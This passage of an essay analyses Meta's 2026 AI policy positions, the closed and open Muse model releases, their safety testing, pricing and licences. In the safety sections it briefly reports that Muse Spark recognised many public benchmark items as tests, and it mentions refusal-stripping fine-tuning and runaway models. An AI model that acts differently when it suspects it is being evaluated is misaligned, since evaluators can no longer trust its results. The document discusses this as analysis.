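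The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with no advertising business to protect, also opposed AB 1709. It asked for a veto because it thought the broad definition of "addictive" would in effect ban under-16s from social media, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Meta's objection could be right even though it suits the company.

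A month earlier, Meta had agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit in which a group of states accused it of building harmful features and misleading the public about them. It also agreed to set time limits for teenagers, mute notifications at certain hours, and offer the option of a feed without personalization. The law Meta objected to takes the personalized feed away instead of letting teenagers turn it off. That difference probably matters a great deal to revenue, since most people leave default settings alone.

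Meta's known opposition to these bills was quieter than its campaign against SB 1047, in which an executive sent Scott Wiener a five-page letter and a policy manager visited a newspaper's editorial board. Meta may have cared less about chatbot rules than about liability for frontier models, or its lobbyists may have preferred to let trade groups talk about children after the Reuters story. The lobbying figures fit the second possibility somewhat better, although they cover many bills. Cullinan's statement is firmer evidence, and it shows that Meta will publicly criticise a law that limits its main product even when open models aren't involved. The belief explanation can't account for that, but it was never meant to explain all of Meta's lobbying.

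### Age checks in app stores

Meta supports laws that require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. In March 2025 Utah became the first state to pass one, and Texas passed a similar law two months later. Meta welcomed Utah's law and has asked Congress for a national one.

Meta's stated reason is convenience and control for parents. A teenager may use dozens of apps, and a parent who approves downloads in one place doesn't have to prove a child's age to each company. Fewer companies would then need to hold copies of identity documents. This fits with Holland's statement to Axios that Meta's national super PAC aims to put "parents in charge."

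Such laws also move costs and legal risk from Meta to Apple and Google. If a 12-year-old gets onto Instagram with an adult's account, Meta can say the store supplied the wrong age. Apple has objected that stores would have to collect sensitive data about people who only want to check the weather. App store age checks don't cover people who open Instagram in a browser, so they can't fully replace checks by Meta.

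California chose a milder version in AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act. It requires an app to request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when someone downloads and launches the app. The business groups that opposed SB 1119 still praised that bill for relying on this system, because companies would not have to build a second one. App makers evidently think age data from the store would make other child-safety laws cheaper to obey.

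Under this arrangement, Meta would get age data for little money but would have to act on it. SB 243's duties towards minors applied only to users whom a company knew to be minors, and a company that receives a user's age bracket from Apple can no longer claim ignorance. Someone who sincerely wanted to protect teenagers could therefore favour these laws.

Meta's support for app-store laws is still hard to connect with openness. In his 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg complained about Apple's power over what Meta could build for the iPhone. These laws give Apple a larger role, because a teenager can't download an app until Apple has checked with a parent. Meta seems willing to accept more control by Apple if Apple also takes on the work. The burden explanation accounts for this if Meta dislikes duties that fall on Meta, rather than all regulation.

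### Pausing or taxing data centers

Data centers need land, water and a great deal of electricity, and people who live near them often complain about all three. Legislators have responded by proposing to pause construction, withdraw tax breaks or regulate water use. The Texas Tribune reports that state and local officials in Texas have clashed over whether to regulate development during a water crisis. Meta has campuses in Fort Worth and Temple and is building another in El Paso.

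Tax exemptions for data centers can save enough money to matter even to Meta. Texas charges a 6.25% state sales tax but exempts equipment for qualifying large data centers. If Meta spent $6 billion of the $10 billion planned for El Paso on equipment that the state would otherwise tax, the exemption would save it $375 million. Meta would save again when it replaced the servers a few years later.

If Texas alone paused new data center construction, Meta could keep running its finished campuses and build elsewhere, though it might lose a year or two on a site that already had power. A tax on electricity or equipment would raise costs at the finished campuses too. Meta might therefore prefer a short pause in one state to a permanent tax, unless other states copied the pause.

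Meta's only stated position is a general call for "pro-innovation regulation" on its political engagement page, which doesn't commit the company on any particular bill. The Daily Beast reported that Meta's committees were active in states weighing a halt to data center construction, which suggests that Meta would resist a halt. But the committees were just as interested in states weighing AI laws, so their spending doesn't show which kind of bill worried Meta more.

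Meta needs computers to train its next model, so it would have a reason to oppose a pause whether it believes in open models or is trying to undercut OpenAI with free ones. OpenAI keeps its best models closed, but it would also have a reason to oppose a pause because it needs the same chips and electricity.

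## The Muse models: closed in April 2026, partly reopened by October

Publishing Llama had cost Meta little income. In 2026 the company built models that customers would pay for, so putting open weights ahead of profit now meant giving up revenue.

### Meta keeps Muse Spark private

Zuckerberg had left room for a closed model in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it opened. He was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, which he expected to raise "novel safety concerns". In the same passage, which Fortune quoted, he wrote that a free society requires empowering people as much as possible. Fortune pointed out that labs also have a commercial reason for care, since publishing a model helps their rivals. Zuckerberg's statement is consistent with expecting dangerous models or with expecting to have one worth selling.

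Both reasons predate the release of the first Muse model. On 6 April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to eventually offer versions of its new models under an open licence, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that release would not add new safety risks. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who joined from the data company Scale AI in 2025, had also indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. Axios saw this as a hedge in which Meta would open enough to win over developers while keeping the models that gave it an edge closed.

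Two days later Meta released Muse Spark inside its assistant, Meta AI, and gave selected users a private preview of developer access. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The Decoder suggested that Meta kept the launch closed because its enormous spending on infrastructure and staff would have to start paying for itself.

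### What Meta's safety tests found

Wang gave a different explanation. According to Telecom Live, he told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk". He thought rival labs were running into the same problem as their models grew.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, had documented the main part of this. Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It uses that rating when a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a small group with moderate skills do complex laboratory work. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Wang's remark that other risks were elevated too has less support, since Meta rated the dangers from cyberattacks and loss of control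 as "moderate or lower". But he was talking about early training, and the ratings describe the finished model.

Meta trained the model and built the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, set up ways to detect people who kept trying, and monitored long-term patterns of use. In its tests, the assistant refused 98% of one set of hazardous biology requests and 99.4% of requests about chemical agents. Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. These safeguards would not work on a privately run copy, so Meta had good reason not to release the weights if it believed its own rating.

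Meta's tests didn't measure how dangerous Muse Spark would have been if its weights had been published. The testers assumed that attackers would have no access to the weights, so they left out malicious fine-tuning. They did test a version without any alignment training, which gives some idea of what an attacker could do after removing the refusals, but not after training the model on new laboratory data. They also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help an expert group design a new biological weapon, because developers didn't have access to the model yet. So Meta had decided on a closed release before it ran many of these tests, or at least had designed them around one.

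Some figures in the report also weaken the case for secrecy. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks that an attacker would have to complete to carry out a real attack.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and delivering chemical weapons | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Making and delivering biological weapons | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
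| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Publishing Muse Spark would probably have added less danger than "high risk" suggests. Somebody planning a biological attack could already have downloaded Model A, which was about as capable overall and slightly better on biology. Caution was still defensible, because withholding Muse Spark denied attackers a stronger model for chemistry and Meta can't take back a release.

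Meta might have reached a different result under its previous rules, the Frontier AI Framework. The test there was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model that roughly matches one already in circulation can hardly do that. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the version that applied to Muse Spark, sets a lower bar by requiring only that a model would "substantially contribute". Meta may have lowered the bar because its staff had come to take these risks more seriously, but the new wording also made it easier to justify keeping a valuable model private. Meta did publish the comparison with model A, which counts in its favour, since a company inventing a safety excuse would have had good reason to leave it out.

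### Meta starts selling access

On 9 July 2026 Meta opened a paid service that gave developers access to Muse Spark 1.1. Quartz (2026) describes this as the first time Meta had charged businesses for access to one of its models, although companies hosting Llama had already been sharing revenue with it. The price was $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg said was roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. He described the goal as strong models "at very low cost". Fortune (2026) found that the model still trailed rivals' flagship models on one coding leaderboard, so the low price partly reflected a weaker product.

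*Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article on the launch, describes Meta as turning, with these models, from an open alternative to OpenAI into a cheap closed competitor. If Meta's aim was to push down the prices its rivals can charge, a cheap paid service does that as well as a free download and also brings in money.

The service also brings in data. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* lists a version of the next model, with the same weights as the ordinary version, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. In return, Meta may train its models on everything the customer sends and receives. A job that uses ten million input tokens and two million output tokens would cost $21 at the July prices for Muse Spark 1.1 and $1.40 at the contributor rate. Meta evidently values the data, though part of the discount may be ordinary promotion. It gets no such data from people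 who run a model on their own machines. If Meta published Muse Spark, it would therefore lose training data as well as fees, and both losses belong under *L* in the release condition, the model income that a company gives up.

### The balance of power in the August essay

Meta announced its return to open weights on 10 August. It released Muse Glimmer, promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and posted a long essay by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*.

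Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however carefully its makers trained it, because people want incompatible things and it would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He concludes that better training can't make AI safe by itself, and that safety has to come from a balance of power, as in a democracy, where people and institutions with competing interests hold one another back. He therefore wants many AI agents, each serving its own user, and several leading labs whose models have different values.

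He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He argues that cybersecurity works the same way. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would find and repair the weak points in their own systems. He mentions that Hugging Face used openly available models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident, which is decent evidence that defenders benefit from open weights.

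The courtroom is a favourable example because the two lawyers argue in front of a judge who can enforce the rules, and neither can win by striking first. Biology is much less favourable, since a neighbour's superintelligent biologist doesn't make anybody immune to a new virus. Zuckerberg treats biology separately. He asks for humility because there are few precedents, and notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have. He says he would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. In the meantime, he wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve cures faster, and labs to keep working to reduce the risk in their models.

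According to Wang, Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights because of biological risk, even though nobody had shown that any model had caused such harm. The company may be more cautious in practice than its chief executive is in theory, or biological risk may have been only part of the reason for keeping the model closed.

Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving AI system might get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants Meta, other labs and like-minded cloud companies to build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while leaving most of the total under people's direction. That would make everybody's safety depend on a few very large companies, which is close to the concentration he warns about. The plan is also an argument for Meta's capital spending, which the company said in July could reach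 $145 billion for the year, according to ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

Others gave more ordinary reasons for the return to open weights. In *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Constellation Research thought that Meta was responding to customer demand, as the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control over their models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short, and to reassure investors. Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would resume releasing "some" open source models, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

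### Zuckerberg's requests to the US government

One of the essay's policy requests is for the freedom to distil, which means training a model on the output of another. Zuckerberg defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta made Glimmer by distilling its own Muse Spark, which is uncontroversial, but the dispute is about learning from other companies' models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. A company that is behind them has more to gain from the practice than they do. Universities and small labs would benefit too, so a sincere believer in openness could ask for the same thing. But Meta banned the practice in the Llama 2 licence, when it was the company being copied, and relaxed the ban a year later.

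He also says American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign labs do, and asks the government to reduce them so that American open models can lead. Meta has a direct stake in this, since authors have sued it over the books it used to train Llama. The same rules apply to closed models, so loosening them would save Meta money and legal trouble even if it stopped releasing open models.

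He argues that slowing American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk, though he allows that taking longer may lead to safer results when American labs are further ahead. Instead of a fixed review before each release, he proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of their models, called checkpoints, during training. Labs would also make a real commitment of staff by sending engineers to help the government repair critical systems. The engineers' help would be especially useful for an open release, because the repairs have to be ready before everyone gets the weights. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that appear at the end of training, and early access gives officials no power to stop a release they consider dangerous.

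A month later, Zuckerberg posted that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months" to work on safety and security, and had done so without asking everyone else to do it first. In October he told the Financial Times that responsibility should rest with individual labs and not with a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC Money's *Meta Muse Wonder models launch to challenge OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Meta could apparently tolerate a delay of several months when it chose the delay itself. Zuckerberg could reply that one company's pause leaves other American labs free to stay ahead of China, whereas a rule would hold them all back. But someone who mainly objects to outside control would take the same position, as the burden explanation predicts.

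He opposes restrictions on foreign open-weight models, even though they are free and compete with Meta's. This doesn't fit the commercial reading well, because a company concerned only with sales might have asked Washington to keep them out of the American market. He wrote that a ban would leave people with worse AI and centralize it. However, he favours export controls on chips, which slow the foreign labs that make these models.

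### Muse Wonder and the warning about powerful models

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model. In an interview quoted in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026), Wang called Wonder and its larger version, Wonder Full, "true frontier models." Meta claims that they rival the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders had hardly had time to check this.

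Meta has kept the weights of both private. Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the job that cost $21 on Muse Spark 1.1 would cost $80. ABC Money found these prices broadly in line with those of rival models, so Meta was no longer undercutting its competitors. Wonder Full was available only to subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. Ordinary users were to get Wonder in the paid version of the Muse app.

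Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had written that "the most dangerous scenario" for control of AI would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". This most naturally describes a lab that uses its best model internally and gives nobody else access. On that reading, Wonder isn't an example, because Meta sells access to it. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to powerful models, so if selling access is enough, the warning is no reason to prefer Meta to either of them.

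On a stricter reading, a company keeps a model for itself as long as it can raise the price, change the terms or cut a customer off. Zuckerberg complained about Apple's power over Meta on the same grounds in 2024, and a business that builds its product on Wonder is in the position he wanted Meta to avoid. In practice, his idea of spreading power has changed from giving people models to giving them access. He now promises free versions for billions of people and paid computing at the lowest possible price. Free access is valuable to people who could never run a large model at home, but Meta still controls the models.

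There may be a good safety reason to withhold Wonder. According to Newsbricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026), Meta claims that the model has its strongest safeguards so far against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while still giving defenders frontier cyber capabilities. An attacker with the weights could probably remove those safeguards and keep the capabilities. A model stronger than Muse Spark would also probably be at least as risky in biology. A company can support openness and still withhold a model because of a specific danger. Wang publicly cited such a danger for Muse Spark, but Meta doesn't seem to have done so for Wonder, so outsiders have to infer one.

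The commercial reason is much easier to find. In the August essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Publishing Wonder would have immediately given every competitor whatever lead Meta had, along with the income from a model that Griffin describes as larger and more expensive to run than Muse Spark.

### Two open models, two very different licences

Three days after Wonder, Meta published Muse Spark Open. The model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

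| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Private | Available in Meta AI, with a preview for selected developers |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Private | $1.25 and $4.25 per million input and output tokens |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Public, 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Private | $4 and $20 per million input and output tokens |
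| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Public, 816 billion | Free to download, but larger firms need Meta's agreement to sell access |

Glimmer has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It contains no user limit, no exclusion for Europeans and no list of forbidden uses. A developer who builds on Glimmer can choose any name for the result, where Llama's terms required one beginning with "Llama". These were the main complaints about Meta's earlier licences, and for Glimmer Meta gave way on all of them. (The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI also asks for information about training data, so the argument over the label may continue.)

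Meta also had little revenue to lose by releasing Glimmer, which has about 4% as many weights as Muse Spark Open. Its model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Optime 30B*, describes it as distilled from Muse Spark for agents. Meta explains on its developer site that an agent that manages someone's schedule and drafts their replies needs deep access to their affairs, which is a sensible reason to run it on their own computer. Many people who want to run such an agent locally wouldn't have paid to send the same material to Meta's servers. *L* was therefore small, and Meta's commercial interests favoured release, as did its beliefs.

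Muse Spark Open is much more valuable, and its licence is stricter. The main condition, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, is that a business that made more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past 12 months, together with its affiliates, must notify Meta and sign a separate commercial agreement before selling access to the model as a service. The $20 million includes revenue unrelated to Muse.

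| Firm | Needs a separate agreement? |
|---|---|
| A bank with revenue of $10 billion that runs the model only for its own staff | No |
| A hosting company with revenue of $15 million and no affiliates | No |
| An engineering company with revenue of $25 million that wants to earn $100,000 by selling access | Yes |
| A start-up with revenue of $1 million in a group with revenue of $30 million | Yes |

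Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a few very large companies, but the new threshold will apply to most established model-hosting companies. Even so, Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) lists Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI among the services offering the model on its first day. Any of them above the threshold have presumably signed an agreement with Meta. Meta seems to want companies to resell the model on terms it has agreed to, probably including payment.

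Like Llama's user limit, the condition has no obvious safety purpose, since a large host has more resources to watch for misuse than a small one. A believer in openness could defend it as a way to pay for the next model, and individuals, universities and most businesses can still run Spark Open for free. But the condition singles out the companies that would compete with Meta's own paid service, as the complement explanation would lead us to expect.

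Commoditizing a complement, in Joel Spolsky's sense, requires hosts to be free to undercut one another. DeepSeek's licences allow that, but Meta's allows it only among small hosts or with Meta's consent, so Spark Open doesn't qualify. Here, Meta looks more like a company protecting the price of something it sells than one lowering the price of something it uses.

### What changed between April and October

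If Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish in April, Meta needs to explain why a later version, Spark Open, was safe to publish in October. According to Mint, Meta gave Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify and run open-weight models on their own, and said the model had met release criteria based on its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

Extra safety training would add little protection if it mainly taught the model to refuse more requests, because an attacker could remove those refusals too. Meta could have done something stronger, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The most convincing evidence would come from tests in which Meta's staff fine-tuned Spark Open as an attacker would and measured what it could then do. They skipped this kind of test in April. Meta has committed in its framework to updating a model's safety report when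 the model moves from a closed deployment to an open release.

Moonshot had also released Kimi K3, a free model, in July, and it scored 85 to Spark Open's 76.4 on a coding test in Meta's own comparison. With a stronger free model available, publishing a weaker one added less danger than it would have in April, which is a respectable safety argument for releasing Spark Open. There was also a commercial argument for the release, because keeping Spark closed protected less income once customers could get a better model for free, at least for coding. In Habibi's economic model, too, a company opens a model when its lead over the best free alternative is small. The timing of the release therefore can't show which argument persuaded Meta.

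In August, a commentary in Tech Policy Press criticized the idea that an open release should face less scrutiny. After several incidents involving AI models, the Trump administration had decided to oversee how companies reduce the risks of highly capable models. The commentary argued that Meta should have to give Muse Spark 1.2 the same rigorous testing as version 1.1, since publishing the weights does nothing to stop a model from running out of control and attacking websites. This is compatible with Meta's stated policy, announced with its framework, that the same standards apply to open, paid and closed releases. If Meta applies them honestly, an open release should be harder to approve than a closed one, because Meta can no longer monitor the model once the weights are out.

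### Who decides that a model is safe enough

Rob Sherman objected that no benchmarks existed for the testing SB 1047 required. Less than two years later, Meta published results from dozens of safety tests and based a release decision on them. One of those tests, WMDP, measures knowledge useful for making weapons and had come out three months before Sherman wrote his objection.

On the biology questions in WMDP, Muse Spark scored 88.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 88.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.1, so the test no longer separates the leading models. A high score also doesn't show that a model could help anyone build a weapon. Muse Spark identified about 20% of samples from public benchmarks as possible tests, compared with 2% of those from Meta's internal benchmarks, which makes some good results harder to trust. In its framework, Meta calls evaluation "a nascent science" and does not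 commit to a fixed set of tests.

But Meta managed to choose tests, set a threshold, find that a model exceeded it and add safeguards, all with imperfect tools. The amended SB 1047 would have required developers to do something fairly similar. The biggest difference is that under the bill a court could have decided after a disaster that Meta had tested carelessly, while under the framework Meta's own officers make the final judgment. Sherman objected partly because the science was missing and partly, it seems, because somebody else would judge Meta's testing. Parts of the framework were also not voluntary by 2026, because SB 53 required developers in California to summarize the risks of internal use for the authorities and to protect employees who report dangers, as the framework promises.

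Wang and Meta's director of alignment and risk made the key decisions about risk for Muse Spark. Wang also ran the lab that built the model, so he had a strong interest in releasing it in some form. The framework gave the board only general oversight of compliance.

In the August essay, Zuckerberg proposed a larger role for the board, whose independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to be the only person deciding how superintelligence is deployed, and he encouraged other labs to adopt similar structures. This is an improvement on letting the head of the lab decide, but it's a limited check because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect directors. A board that blocked a model he badly wanted to release might not stay in office for long. Directors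 also have a duty to shareholders, who benefit when Meta sells Wonder and may benefit less when it gives a model away.

### The pull of Chinese open-weight models

Meta's return to open weights is probably partly a response to China. According to Nolan, free models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had come uncomfortably close to the best American ones by August, and Zuckerberg presented Meta's open models as the American answer. Mint described Spark Open in the same way. Meta calls it the most capable open-weight model from an American company, a careful wording that avoids a comparison with Kimi K3, which leads in coding. Arab 48 reports that Spark Open beat Kimi K3 in a test of choosing and using software tools.

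Meta has a sound commercial reason to compete with free Chinese models. If developers settle on Kimi or DeepSeek, they will build their tools for those models first, and Meta will have to adapt. As Nolan points out, competing also gives Meta an argument for government support, and a request to relax the rules on training data sounds better if its stated purpose is to compete with China rather than to help Meta.

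Someone who believes in openness could also care about the same competition. Without an open American model, businesses and public bodies that won't use a Chinese one would have to use weaker free models or pay a closed provider. Wang wanted developers to have an open American option, according to Axios, and a desire to spread American values is at least partly separate from Meta's revenue. But that aim is narrower than spreading power to everyone, and Zuckerberg's support for chip controls shows he doesn't want every country to have an equal share of that power.

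Chinese companies face similar choices. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models for anyone to download, but Axios noted in April that it had kept its most powerful new ones private. Its managers had no obvious reason to share Zuckerberg's fears about concentrated power or to rely on Meta's tests of Muse Spark, yet they too kept their best models to sell.
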